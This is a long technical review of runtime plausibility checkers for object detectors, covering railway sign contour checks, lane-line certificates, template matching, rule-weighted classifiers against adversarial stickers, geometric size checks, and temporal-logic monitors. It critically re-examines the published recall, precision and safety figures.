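For the nano network, $N - D$ is 74,935 − 58,003 = 16,932. The formula gives 40,563 / 57,495 = 0.71 before the check and 32,902 / 49,834 = 0.66 after it. The 7,661 correct detections that the checker rejected are therefore missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Roßbach and Leuschel don't state this formula. They define recall as the share of all real signs that are detected, and they describe the 7,661 rejections as new false negatives, which would keep them in the denominator. The 2023 article divided by all the signs.

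Using all 74,935 signs changes the picture, including the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Model (2025) | Recall, published | Recall over all signs | F1, published | F1 over all signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano | 0.71 → 0.66 | 0.54 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| small | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.65 → 0.53 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.77 → 0.69 |
| medium | 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.56 → 0.50 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.66 → 0.67 |

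The reported gains in F1 mostly vanish. This does little harm to Roßbach and Leuschel's main argument, because they say the checker wasn't meant to improve scores. It does weaken a claim in the final report, where Leuschel and colleagues credit improvements in the algorithm with keeping the loss of recall to a minimum. The nano and small networks lost a larger share of their correct detections in the second published test than in the first, while the medium network's loss fell by less than one percentage point. These counts show no clear improvement in the algorithm, though they don't prove that it got worse, because the images changed too.

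### Which false detections there were to catch

According to the 2025 article, Roßbach and Leuschel compared the class of each detection with that of the labelled sign whose centre was closest to the centre of the detected box. If the classes matched, they counted the detection as correct, however badly the box fitted.

The rule has no limit on distance. Suppose an image contains one pasted stop sign on the left, and the detector reports another on a lamp at the far right. The nearest label is the pasted sign's, so the false detection counts as correct. The table then records a lost correct detection if the checker rightly rejects it, and a success if the checker wrongly accepts it. Images with a single sign must have been common, since the average was about 1.6 signs per image. The true numbers of correct detections lost and of the few false acceptances could therefore differ somewhat from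 the published ones, and we can't tell by how much without looking at the boxes.

The rule counted two kinds of false detection, a pasted sign given the wrong class and a ghost whose nearest label had another class. Roßbach and Leuschel excluded real signs in the footage from the analysis because these had no labels. The paper doesn't break down the totals, so the dangerous error, a stop sign reported as Sh1 or Wn7, could account for most of the nano network's 17,440 false detections or very few.

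They deliberately used strong disturbances to provoke errors, and expected the networks to do poorly on images so unlike the training data. In 2025, the medium network, which had scored best on real images, made more than three times as many false detections as the small one. Such errors are useful for testing a checker, but a detector on a working locomotive would make a different mix of errors. A false detection in a badly blurred image may be easy to reject because no clean contours are left. A well-lit photograph of another railway sign with two pale halves would be a harder test.

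Neither article compares the checker with the simplest alternative, raising the detector's confidence threshold, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement requires geometry.

### Why near zero is not a rate for real track

Across both tests and all three networks, the checker accepted 7 of 44,705 false detections. For 2025 alone, Roßbach and Leuschel report a precision of about 99.9982%, which matches the pooled result for the three networks (110,538 correct out of 110,540 accepted). These figures are not error rates for a railway.

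With independent trials, this would be partly justified. If a checker makes no errors in $n$ independent trials, the highest error rate $p$ still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The contour check rejected all 10,135 of the medium network's false detections in 2025, which would then put the rate of false acceptance below about 0.03%.

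But the trials weren't independent. If the program used at most one level of each disturbance, a single sign picture has 2 × 3 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 432 variants. If there were ten original pictures, for example, they would produce 4,320 variants, and each would have to appear about 17 times to fill 74,935 places. If the checker handles one variant correctly, it will probably handle near-copies correctly too. If the 10,135 rejections amount to only 20 distinct cases, the same calculation allows a false acceptance rate of up to 14%. Pooling the three networks doesn't help, because all three processed the same images.

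Dario and colleagues faced the same problem with pictures of runways. Their 7,868 suitable training images covered only 27 runways, and they judged pictures of the same runway too similar to split at random between training and validation, so they divided the set by runway. The equivalent here would be to count results per original sign picture and per stretch of track.

New footage only partly solves this. The checker processes nothing outside the box, and in a correct detection the pasted sign fills most of the box. The 2025 videos therefore gave the checker new ghosts to reject but didn't make the signs more varied.

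The disturbances tested include no rotation or change of perspective. Noise, blur and brightness changes don't alter the bar's direction, and a flip only mirrors it. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well the checker works on signs that lean or are photographed at an angle, which are the cases the angular tolerance is meant for. Roßbach and Leuschel wrote in 2023 that any real application would need field tests.

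### Tighter and looser tolerances

Both articles report results for only one set of tolerances, so they don't show how many more correct detections a tighter set would remove or a looser one would keep.

An invented example shows the shape of the trade. Suppose the measured angles of real Sh1 signs scatter around 45 degrees in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, while the angles of random clutter are spread evenly from 0 to 180 degrees. The condition on the expected angle would then have these effects:

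| Tolerance | Real Sh1 signs rejected | Clutter accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 8° | 32% | 9% |
| 12° | 13% | 13% |
| 18° (prototype) | 2% | 20% |
| 22° | 0.6% | 24% |

Clutter must also pass the other conditions, so much less of it would get through in practice. As the check is tightened, it loses more real signs relative to the clutter it removes. Going from 18 to 12 degrees loses 11 percentage points of real signs and removes 7 points of clutter, while going from 12 to 8 degrees loses another 18 points of real signs and removes only 4 points of clutter.

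Some rejections would remain at any tolerance. If a sign is so small or blurred that its bar merges with the white halves, the program finds no pair of contours to measure, so wider limits on area and angle would not help. Roßbach and Leuschel mention both failed contour detection and features slightly out of range as causes, but they don't say how often each occurred. The proportion matters because looser limits can prevent only the second kind of rejection.

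Adding more checks leads to a similar trade-off. In their runway experiment, Dario and colleagues used a network that was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 test images. A monitor of the network's internal values caught 20% of the images the network got wrong and rejected 8% of those it got right. With two more checks, one on the aircraft's position and attitude and one on image properties such as brightness, the system caught 48% of the images the network got wrong but rejected 39% of those it got right. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too high for safety-critical use. Their errors included missed runways and misplaced boxes, which the contour check isn't designed to catch, and their test images showed 79 runways that the network had never seen, so the contour check's much better figures aren't directly comparable.

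### When the checker rejects a stop sign

On the track, the consequences of a lost detection depend on the sign, although so far all lost detections have counted the same. Rejecting a false "track free" report at a stop sign can prevent a collision. But if the checker rejects a correct "stop" report and the control software treats the rejection as no sign at all, the checker has created a new hazard.

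Even rejecting a false "track free" detection helps only if the locomotive needs confirmed permission to move. If it keeps moving whenever it has no valid detection, it will pass the stop sign anyway.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose a measure that takes such effects into account. They give every outcome a safety score and define the safety gain of a monitor as the average difference that it makes over $n$ test inputs:

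$$SG = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R_{\text{with monitor}}(x_i) - R_{\text{without monitor}}(x_i)\big)$$

The gain is negative if the monitor's wrong rejections cause more danger than its correct rejections prevent. The availability cost separately measures the loss of useful operation.

Gruteser and colleagues found a negative gain in their simulated shunting yard. Their program chose video images to match the train's position and the state of the signals, passed them to a YOLOv8 detector and moved the train according to the result. They ran 500 simulations for each setting, with and without a map of signal positions. With the map, the train stopped if the detector found nothing where a signal had to be. A run ended when a dangerous situation arose or the train could go no further.

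| Checker applied to | Safe runs, no map | Distance, no map | Safe runs, with map | Distance, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no signals | 100% | 6.4 | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| all except stop signals | 100% | 6.1 | 80.4% | 247.0 |
| all signals | 63.2% | 221.2 | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The perfect safety in the first two rows without a map is worthless, because the detector soon reported a stop signal that wasn't there and the train never got going. The full check removed every false detection and let the train move. But with the map, it reduced the share of safe runs from 82.8% to 63.0%, a safety gain of about −0.20 if a safe run scores 1 and an unsafe one 0.

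Gruteser and colleagues traced the failures to a particular sequence of events. The train correctly detects a permission signal, which then changes to stop. The detector detects the change, but the checker rejects the new detection. The map no longer helps because the train has already detected a signal at that position, so the train drives past the stop signal.

The number of correct detections that reached the controller with the map fell from 9,155 to 2,094. The runs unfolded differently, so this drop doesn't give an exact rejection rate. But the trains covered only about 13% less distance, which suggests that the checker rejected a much larger share of correct detections on these video images than the 9% to 19% it rejected on pasted signs.

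Exempting stop signals from the check restored most of the safety, and the remaining gap between 80.4% and 82.8% could be due to chance over 500 runs. The exemption also brought back the false detections (20,993, compared with 20,611 without the check), so nearly all of them in this yard must have been false stops. False stops cause delays, and the simulation offers little evidence about the false "track free" reports that the checker was meant to prevent.

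The response to a rejection should therefore depend on the class. A locomotive can ignore an unconfirmed "track free" and wait, but it should obey an unconfirmed "stop" until better evidence arrives, even if this causes some needless halts.

The tolerances could differ in the same way, with a wide range of angles for stop signs (Sh0) and a narrow one for Sh1. The ranges don't overlap as long as the tolerances add up to less than 45 degrees, so 30 degrees for Sh0 and 12 for Sh1 would work. The printed condition on similar angles is instead strictest for stop signs, where a false rejection does the most harm.

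## Other shape checks: lane lines, templates and sign attributes

Contour conditions apply only to objects with parts that a program can outline and measure. Lane lines don't enclose an area, and many road signs differ only in their pictograms, so researchers have described both in other ways.

### Lane lines: parallel, well spaced and visible

In the lane-line version of certified control, the certificate contains the camera image, the two lines the perception software found, a matrix for converting between the camera's view and a view from above, and brightness thresholds. Jackson and colleagues describe each line by a second-degree polynomial in the view from above, where the borders of a straight lane are parallel instead of converging towards the horizon. At a distance $y$ ahead of the car, the left and right lines have sideways positions $L(y)$ and $R(y)$.

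The checker first tests the geometry. It measures the width of the lane at points along the left line, each time at a right angle to that line. Jackson and colleagues state this only in words, but one way to write the width $d(y)$ is

$$R\big(y - t\,L'(y)\big) = L(y) + t, \qquad d(y) = t\,\sqrt{1 + L'(y)^2}$$

where $L'$ is the slope of the left line and $t$ is the sideways distance to the point where the perpendicular meets the right line. The pair passes if the width is nearly constant and its average is close to the regulation width $W$:

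$$\max d - \min d \le \delta_1 \qquad |\bar d - W| \le \delta_2$$

Lanes on American freeways are 12 feet wide, so $W$ is about 3.66 metres. Jackson and colleagues don't give the tolerances.

Measuring straight across gives the wrong lane width on a bend, although it would be simpler. Take $L(y) = 0.005y^2$ and $R(y) = 0.005y^2 + 3.66$, a bend with a radius of about 100 metres. The sideways gap is 3.66 metres everywhere, yet 40 metres ahead the lane is only 3.41 metres wide. A curve exactly parallel to a parabola also isn't a parabola, so a check that uses two second-degree polynomials needs some tolerance even for a perfect bend.

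A controller could pass this test with invented lines, so the checker also compares them with the image. It marks every pixel that is brighter than a threshold or lies on a sharp edge, which gives a black-and-white image $P$. It then converts each line to the camera's view and builds a filter $K$, with positive values along the line and negative values beside it. Sliding the filter across the left or right side of the image gives a score for each offset $(u, v)$, known as the cross-correlation:

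$$C[u,v] = \sum_{i,j} K[i,j]\,P[i+u,\,j+v]$$

The line passes if the highest score is above a threshold and occurs where the line is supposed to be. The filter's negative values keep large bright areas from passing as lines. For example, with a filter of three values, (−1, 2, −1), a thin line (0, 1, 0) scores 2, but a uniformly bright patch (1, 1, 1) scores 0. The lower part of the filter has more weight because errors close to the car matter more.

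Jackson and colleagues ran the tests on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, including drives on ordinary streets and on a rainy night. The checker caught several wrong pairs of lines, all of which openpilot corrected on its own within a few seconds. Some of the wrong lines looked plausible in the camera image and were obviously wrong only from above. On a model car, the researchers used extra strips of tape to mislead a simple lane finder, and the checker rejected every wrong pair. They don't say how many wrong lines the checker accepted or how many right ones it rejected, only that it was correct "in most cases".

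The researchers describe two causes of false rejection. Cars queuing at traffic lights hid the lines, and one line was too faded to reach the required score. In the design, the controller sets brightness thresholds to suit the image, but the recordings didn't include these thresholds, so the researchers used constants. They argue that a faded line is weak evidence for a lane, and that self-driving cars may need better road markings.

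Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop. The lane tests for the model car took 325 lines of code, about ten times as many as the LiDAR checker. Jackson and colleagues haven't formally verified the lane tests.

The conversion matrix is a weak point. An earlier version of the checker used a fixed matrix, which worked poorly on bends and at different camera angles, so the researchers let the controller supply it. But if the controller's matrix is wrong, two markings that converge on the road could appear parallel in the top-down view and still match the image. The checker could limit this error by accepting only matrices close to the one for the camera's calibrated position.

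Even if the matrix is correct, the markings may not be the ones to follow. At roadworks, the old lines may still be parallel, correctly spaced and clearly visible after temporary lines have replaced them. Jackson and colleagues consider the lane certificate less trustworthy than the LiDAR one for this kind of reason, since a lane line is a convention rather than a physical fact like an obstacle.

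### Comparing a sign with a stored picture

A template check measures how much of a detected sign differs from a template, which is a stored black-and-white picture of the sign. *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (Rezaei, 2026) applies this check to German road signs. The paper is an English version of a 2019 master's thesis, and its detector, YOLOv2, is several generations older than the one in the railway tests.

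The program first segments the photograph by assigning every pixel to one of two groups. Grouping pixels by colour alone leaves specks, so the program alternates between smoothing the image and regrouping the pixels. It adapts the amount of smoothing to the image. Rezaei also tried a simpler combination of smoothing and grouping, but it didn't preserve the structure of small signs well enough.

The program then cuts the detector's box out of the segmented image and resizes it to match the template of the reported class. With $S$ for the cut-out, $T_c$ for the template of class $c$ and $N$ for the number of pixels, the difference is

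$$d_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |S(i) - T_c(i)|$$

Since every value is 0 or 1, $d_c$ is the share of pixels that disagree. A 5 by 5 grid is enough to show how this works. Let $T$ be the template of a triangular sign and $S$ a slightly ragged segmentation of a real one:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0\\0&1&1&1&0\\0&1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0&0\\0&1&1&0&0\\0&1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

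They differ in one pixel in each of the second, fourth and fifth rows, so $d = 3/25 = 0.12$. A round sign that fills the grid except for its four corners differs from the template in 12 pixels, so $d = 0.48$.

The segmentation doesn't determine which group is black and which is white. If the program swaps them, the 22 pixels that agreed now disagree, and $d$ becomes 0.88 although the shape is the same. Swapping always turns $d$ into $1 - d$. Rezaei found that signs of the right class gave values between 0 and about 0.27, or between about 0.72 and 1 after a swap, while other signs and background mostly fell in between. The check therefore treats values in either of these ranges as a match and values in between as a mismatch.

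A template also requires an accurate box. If the box is one column too far to the left, the triangle appears one column too far to the right:

$$S_{\text{shifted}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1&0\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Nine pixels now disagree, so $d$ is 0.36 and the check fails, even with perfect segmentation. Yet this box has an IoU of 0.67 with the correct one, enough to count as a good detection at the usual threshold of 0.5. The contour check is less sensitive to such shifts because areas and angles don't depend on where the sign is in the crop, as long as the whole sign is inside it.

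Rezaei reports that the check raised mAP from 0.680 to 0.713 and added about 0.01 seconds to a running time of 0.66 seconds per image. Another version used the template differences as an extra signal during training, then ran the detector without the check. It reached an mAP of 0.697 with almost no extra running time.

These results are weak evidence for the method. The test set had 300 images, 30 for each of ten classes, so one more correct detection raises mAP by roughly 1/300, and the gain of 0.033 is equivalent to about ten signs. If mAP were a simple proportion, its standard error on 300 images would be about 0.027, not much less than the gain. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than this suggests because Rezaei tested both versions on the same images, but Rezaei gives only one result for each.

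The images were also artificial. The program blended signs from one collection into street scenes from another, at places where a sign already stood. Rezaei chose the limits of 0.27 and 0.72 from differences seen in the experimental data and doesn't say whether this included the test images. According to the description, the program could either reject a detection after a mismatch or correct its class. It is unclear which it did, so the gain can't be credited to rejection alone. Rezaei also doesn't report how many correct detections were lost.

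Rezaei restricts the conclusions to this experiment and says a larger set of signs would require new work on the templates and limits. A newer detector would presumably make fewer mistakes than one that scores 0.680, and the check might not catch the remaining ones.

### Rules that a classifier can outvote

Attackers can mislead a classifier with adversarial images, which contain changes that a person would hardly notice or would ignore, such as a few stickers on a stop sign. The stickers usually leave the sign's outline intact, so a program can still use the octagonal shape as evidence that the sign is a stop sign.

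*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) combines a road-sign classifier with rules of this kind. A "preventative" rule gives a necessary condition, such as "if the sign is a stop sign, it is an octagon", and a "permissive" rule gives a sufficient one, such as "if the sign is an octagon, it is a stop sign". Separate neural networks detect octagons, triangles and other features in the image.

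Each rule has a weight instead of a veto. Let $o$ be 1 if the final answer is "stop sign" and 0 if not, and let $s_*$ be the classifier's answer. The answers of the other networks are $s_i$ for permissive rules and $s_j$ for preventative ones. The probability of each final answer is then

$$P(o) \propto \exp\Big(b_o + w_*\mathbb{1}[o = s_*] + \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \Rightarrow o] + \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}[o \Rightarrow s_j]\Big)$$

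The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The constant $b_o$ accounts for some answers being more common than others.

Suppose the classifier has a weight of 2, both octagon rules have a weight of 3, and $b_o$ is 0. This table compares the result with a hard check that only accepts or rejects reported stop signs:

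| Classifier | Octagon network | Log-odds of "stop sign" | Probability | Hard check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop sign | octagon | 2 + 3 = 5 | 99% | accept |
| stop sign | no octagon | 2 − 3 = −1 | 27% | reject |
| other sign | octagon | 3 − 2 = 1 | 73% | no stop sign to check |
| other sign | no octagon | −2 − 3 = −5 | 1% | no stop sign to check |

In the sticker attack (third row), the classifier no longer recognizes the stop sign, and the permissive rule restores the classification. A checker that can only reject detections could not do this. The rule works only after somebody has found the sign and cropped the image to it, because the rules don't search the scene for signs the detector missed.

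The disadvantage appears if the preventative rule has a weight of 1. The second row then gives 2 − 1 = 1, and the system reports a stop sign with 73% probability although it found no octagon. The rule becomes a hard check as its weight grows without limit, and only a hard check lets an engineer say that every accepted stop sign passed the octagon test.

Gürel and colleagues learn the weights from examples, and the result depends on how common they assume attacks to be. In their main results, they use different assumptions for different kinds of attack, but they also report consistent gains with one assumption for all of them.

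These are some of the accuracies they measured:

| Test images | Classifier alone | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| 40 stop signs with stickers | 5% | 87.5% |
| The same, with a classifier trained to withstand small patches | 90% | 100% |
| 12 types of sign, unaltered | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| 12 types, each pixel value changed by up to 8 of 255 | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| 12 types, each pixel value changed by up to 32 of 255 | 3.6% | 26.1% |

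The second row shows that special training alone could correct most of these errors, which makes the first row less impressive. After that training, the rules added only 4 signs out of 40. The researchers also placed the stickers digitally and didn't test the effects of distance, angle or light.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers never gave the attacker full access to the octagon network. They gave full access only to the main classifier, and they also attacked a substitute trained to imitate the whole system. The octagon network judges the sign's shape after a conventional program separates the sign from the background and keeps only the border pixels. An attacker who knew this could try to fool that network too. The system is also much harder to verify than the contour check because 18 separate networks assist the classifier.

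Gürel and colleagues prove that many imperfect rules can give a reliable answer. In a simplified case with $n$ rules of each kind, the accuracy is at least

$$1 - e^{-2n(\alpha - \varepsilon)^2}$$

$\alpha$ is the probability that a rule's network gives correct support in the cases the rule is meant for, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that it gives incorrect support in the others. With $\alpha = 0.8$, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $n = 10$, the accuracy is at least 99.3%. The proof assumes the networks err independently. In the actual system, they all use the same program to separate the sign from its background, so one bad separation could cause errors in many of them at once.

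Later work has kept the idea of attributes but changed how they enter the decision. *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) builds its rules from training examples. One such rule requires a red triangle with a "road narrows" symbol. A network estimates the probability of each colour, shape, symbol and text, and a second model gives the probability of each class $y$ for every combination of attributes $a_1, \ldots, a_K$. The system adds up the combinations:

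$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a_1,\ldots,a_K} P(y \mid a_1,\ldots,a_K)\,\prod_{k=1}^{K} P(a_k \mid x)$$

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, show that the resistance of a neural probabilistic circuit to attacks depends only on the network that reads the attributes. The reasoning on top adds no weakness, but it can make up for misread attributes only if the classes are far enough apart.

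In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) use descriptions of signs only during training. They report better resistance to every physical attack they tried, with no extra work at run time. However, no separate program tests the description while the car is driving, so the method produces no verdict that could block a wrong detection.

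### Signs with the same outline

A rule about a sign's outline can't distinguish a speed limit of 50 from one of 120, because both signs are round with a red border. Gürel and colleagues used 12 types of sign, six of which had a unique border. For the other six, they needed rules about the content, such as digits or the direction of an arrow, and further networks to recognise it.

The pictogram in a template may cover too few pixels to affect the result of the check. Rezaei's classes include speed limits of 30 and 80. If the first digit fits into a rectangle a quarter as wide and half as high as the box, templates that differ only in that digit differ in at most 12.5% of their pixels. That is less than half the 27% limit, so a well-segmented 80 would pass as a 30. A better test would compare the sign with all ten templates and require the reported class to be the closest match.

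The same limit would barely separate the railway signs. Suppose the white disc fills the box and the black bar is a fifth as wide as the disc. The templates of Sh0 (stop) and Sh1 (stop lifted) then differ in about 28% of their pixels. A stop sign would match the Sh1 template once it leaned 7 degrees towards the diagonal, whereas the contour check wouldn't accept it as Sh1 until it leaned 27 degrees. Rezaei chose the limit for road signs, and a designer could set a tighter one for the railway, but the example shows how little a whole-image average responds to the angle of the bar, which distinguishes the two signs.

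For attributes, Chen and Zhao give an exact measure of separation. They count the attributes in which two classes differ and call the smallest count for any pair $d_{\min}$. Their improved method pools the probabilities of combinations that are close to a class, and the number of misread attributes it can absorb is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{d_{\min} - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Correcting a single misread attribute therefore requires every pair of classes to differ in at least three. Two warning signs that differ only in their symbol have a distance of 1, so $r$ is 0. Sh0 and Sh1 are in the same position, because they differ only in the bar's direction. If the program misreads that direction, no rule about the other attributes can expose the mistake.

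## Checks on size, position and change between frames

Contour, lane-line and template checks rely on finding visual features in the pixels, so they can fail when the image is dark or blurred. Other checks need only the detector's boxes, classes and confidence scores. They test whether a box has a plausible size for its place in the image, or whether the detections in one frame are consistent with those in the next. Because they don't depend on an object's outline, they can also cover pedestrians and cyclists, which have no fixed shape.

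### How tall a pedestrian should look

In the pinhole model of a camera, all light passes through one point and falls on a flat sensor behind it. An object and its image then form similar triangles that meet at that point. If the object has height $H$ and stands at distance $Z$, its height in pixels is

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

where the focal length $f$ is the distance from the point to the sensor, expressed in pixels.

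A single camera doesn't measure $Z$, but on a flat road it follows from where the box meets the ground. Suppose the camera looks straight ahead from a height of $c$ metres. A point on the road is $c$ metres lower than the camera, so by the same triangles it appears $v = fc/Z$ pixels below the horizon. For an object that stands on the road, $v$ is the gap between the horizon and the bottom edge of the box. The box therefore implies a distance and a real height:

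$$Z = \frac{fc}{v} \qquad H = \frac{fc}{v}\cdot\frac{h}{f} = \frac{c\,h}{v}$$

For example, if a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is 1.5 metres above the road and the bottom edge of a box is 75 pixels below the horizon, the object is 1,000 × 1.5 / 75 = 20 metres away. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at that distance should be 1,000 × 1.7 / 20 = 85 pixels high. If the detector labels a box 300 pixels high there "pedestrian", the person would have to be 1.5 × 300 / 75 = 6 metres tall, so the checker can reject the detection.

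With limits of 1.0 and 2.1 metres, to allow for children and tall adults, the check would accept any pedestrian box between 50 and 105 pixels high at that spot. A car 1.5 metres high falls within this range, so a car that the detector reports as a pedestrian would pass. A limit on width, calculated with the same formula, would help, because at 20 metres a car 1.8 metres wide covers 90 pixels and a person half a metre wide covers 25.

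The calculation assumes flat ground, a known camera angle and a fully visible object. This table shows what the check would calculate for a correctly detected 1.7-metre-tall pedestrian when one assumption fails. The cases are invented and use the same camera.

| Situation | Bottom edge below assumed horizon | Box height | Implied distance | Implied height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m away, all assumptions hold | 75 px | 85 px | 20 m | 1.7 m |
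| 20 m away, on ground 1 m higher than the car | 25 px | 85 px | 60 m | 5.1 m |
| 20 m away, camera tilted down by 1° | 57.5 px | 85 px | 26 m | 2.2 m |
| 60 m away, camera tilted down by 1° | 7.5 px | 28 px | 200 m | 5.7 m |
| 20 m away, a parked car hides the lower 0.8 m | 35 px | 45 px | 43 m | 1.9 m |

The hill and the tilted camera cause false rejections. Cars tilt forward when they brake, so the check may be least reliable when the car is braking for a pedestrian. The error also grows with distance, because a one-degree tilt moves the whole image by about 17 pixels, and a distant pedestrian's feet are only slightly more than that from the horizon.

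The parked car causes a worse problem because the detection passes even though the implied distance is more than twice the real one. The height check does not detect this error because a person's head is close to the camera's height, so the top of the box stays near the horizon however much of the legs is visible. If the lowest metre of a 3.8-metre-high lorry were hidden, the implied height would be 8.4 metres and the detection would fail the check. A system that uses this formula to calculate distances therefore needs another source of distance measurements, such as LiDAR.

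### Limits learned from labelled images

Engineers can take limits from the ground-truth labels on images instead of calculating them. In *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) divide the image into rectangular regions. For each class, their program records which regions contained the centre of a labelled box, and the smallest and largest box sizes in each. A detection is abnormal if its class never occurred in that part of the image or its size is outside the recorded range.

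The record can also cover several frames in a row. In the paper's example, two labelled cars move from region 3 to region 6. One changes in size from 2.8 to 2.9, and the other from 2.7 to 3. The program merges them into a single entry for cars, with sizes of 2.7 to 2.8 in region 3 and then 2.9 to 3 in region 6. If the detector later reports a car that goes from 2.8 in region 3 to 3.2 in region 6, the monitor raises an alarm about its size. If the detector reports a truck moving from region 2 to region 4, the monitor raises an alarm about its location because no labelled truck made that move.

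This method doesn't require the camera's height or angle, and hills in the training data widen the limits automatically, but the checks are less precise. Chen and colleagues divided images of 1,242 by 375 pixels into 54 regions, each 138 pixels wide and 62.5 high. With the camera from the pedestrian example, a region just below the horizon would contain the centres of all fully visible 1.7-metre pedestrians more than about 10 metres away, whose boxes are up to 163 pixels high. A 150-pixel box that ends 90 pixels below the horizon has its centre in the same region and would pass, although it implies a person 2.5 metres tall. The limits also never tighten, so one badly drawn label can loosen them permanently.

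The researchers tested the monitor on KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. They built the record from eleven scenes and used others for testing, first by planting random errors in correct labels and then by running the monitor on the output of the Faster R-CNN detector. In one case, the detector labeled a traffic light as a van, and the monitor rejected the label because no van in that region had been so small.

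The monitor also checks for changes of class. Most tracking programs, which link the detections of one object from frame to frame, only match objects of the same class. If the network relabels a car as a van, such a tracker records that a car has disappeared and a van has appeared. Chen and colleagues therefore have the tracker match boxes without using their classes, and then compare the classes of the matched boxes. Since the tracker can confuse neighbouring objects, the monitor can check every object within a distance $\delta$ of the predicted position and raise an alarm only if none of them has the old class.

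The columns for the detector in this table add up the five scenes that the researchers tested. They checked those alarms by hand.

| Type of alarm | Planted errors found | False alarms on planted errors | Correct alarms on detector | False alarms on detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal location | 27 of 34 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Abnormal size | 47 of 50 | 6 | 42 | 8 |
| Lost object | 109 of 112 | 10 | 486 | 79 |
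| Class switch | 180 of 180 | 2 | 153 | 14 |

On the detector's output, 685 of 786 alarms (87%) were correct. Chen and colleagues give a success rate of 84%. Neither figure measures how many errors the monitor missed, because the researchers examined only its alarms. The planted errors give a miss rate, but a randomly altered label is probably easier to spot than a detector's real mistake.

Limits on size and location produced only 54 of the 786 alarms. Nearly all the others came from comparing consecutive frames, and most of those concerned lost objects. When the detector misses an object, there is no detection for a single-frame check to test, but a comparison with the previous frame can reveal the miss if the detector had found the object at least once.

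By Chen and colleagues' definition, if the tracker's position error never exceeds $\delta$, an object that keeps its class and stays detected never causes an alarm. They state instead that the monitor will always detect a class switch under this bound, but it can miss one. If two cars drive side by side and the detector relabels one as a van, the other may be close enough that the monitor still finds a car and raises no alarm. The experiments set $\delta$ to 0, which avoids this problem but caused the two false alarms about class switches in the planted test.

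The monitor took 0.04 to 0.07 seconds per frame on average, depending on the scene, and 0.155 seconds at worst, which is too long at ten frames per second. Most of the delay came from the tracker, and Chen and colleagues suggest using a simpler one or abandoning a check that takes too long. *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions*, by Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), develops the method further. Their version checks each frame against a record of the training labels and uses a relaxed tracking algorithm to check that consecutive frames are consistent. They report that the two checks together found most of the abnormal detections in tests with public datasets and open-source detectors.

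### A rule about a cyclist

Class switches contributed to the fatal Uber crash of 2018. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) note that several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the software didn't settle on one class for her and so couldn't predict her path. They argue that engineers should specify precisely how a perception system should behave over time, then test recordings against those specifications.

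Temporal logic can express such expectations because it adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Its common forms describe a fixed set of signals, such as speed and brake pressure, but the number of objects in a video changes from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) therefore adds variables that stand for objects. Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues proposed TQTL in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* as a way to measure perception quality without ground truth, and tried it on the detectors YOLO and SqueezeDet.

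A formula from Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, shows how the notation works:

$$\Box\,x.\,\forall id@x.\Big[\big(C(x,id)=\text{cyclist}\wedge P(x,id)>0.7\big)\Rightarrow \Box\,y.\big(x\le y\le x+5\Rightarrow C(y,id)=\text{cyclist}\wedge P(y,id)>0.6\big)\Big]$$

The square means "at this frame and every later one". The $x$ after it stores the number of the current frame so later parts of the formula can refer to it. $\forall id@x$ means "for every object in frame $x$". $C$ is the object's class and $P$ is its confidence score. In words, whenever the detector reports a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it must keep reporting that object as a cyclist, with confidence above 0.6, for the next five frames.

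Hekmatnejad and colleagues publish a trace of six KITTI frames, 0.04 seconds apart, with detections from a system based on SqueezeDet. These are the entries for object 2:

| Frame | Class | Confidence | Cyclist above 0.7? | Cyclist above 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| 1 | cyclist | 0.57 | no | no |
| 2 | pedestrian | 0.65 | no | no |
| 3 | cyclist | 0.59 | no | no |
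| 4 | pedestrian | 0.80 | no | no |
| 5 | cyclist | 0.62 | no | yes |

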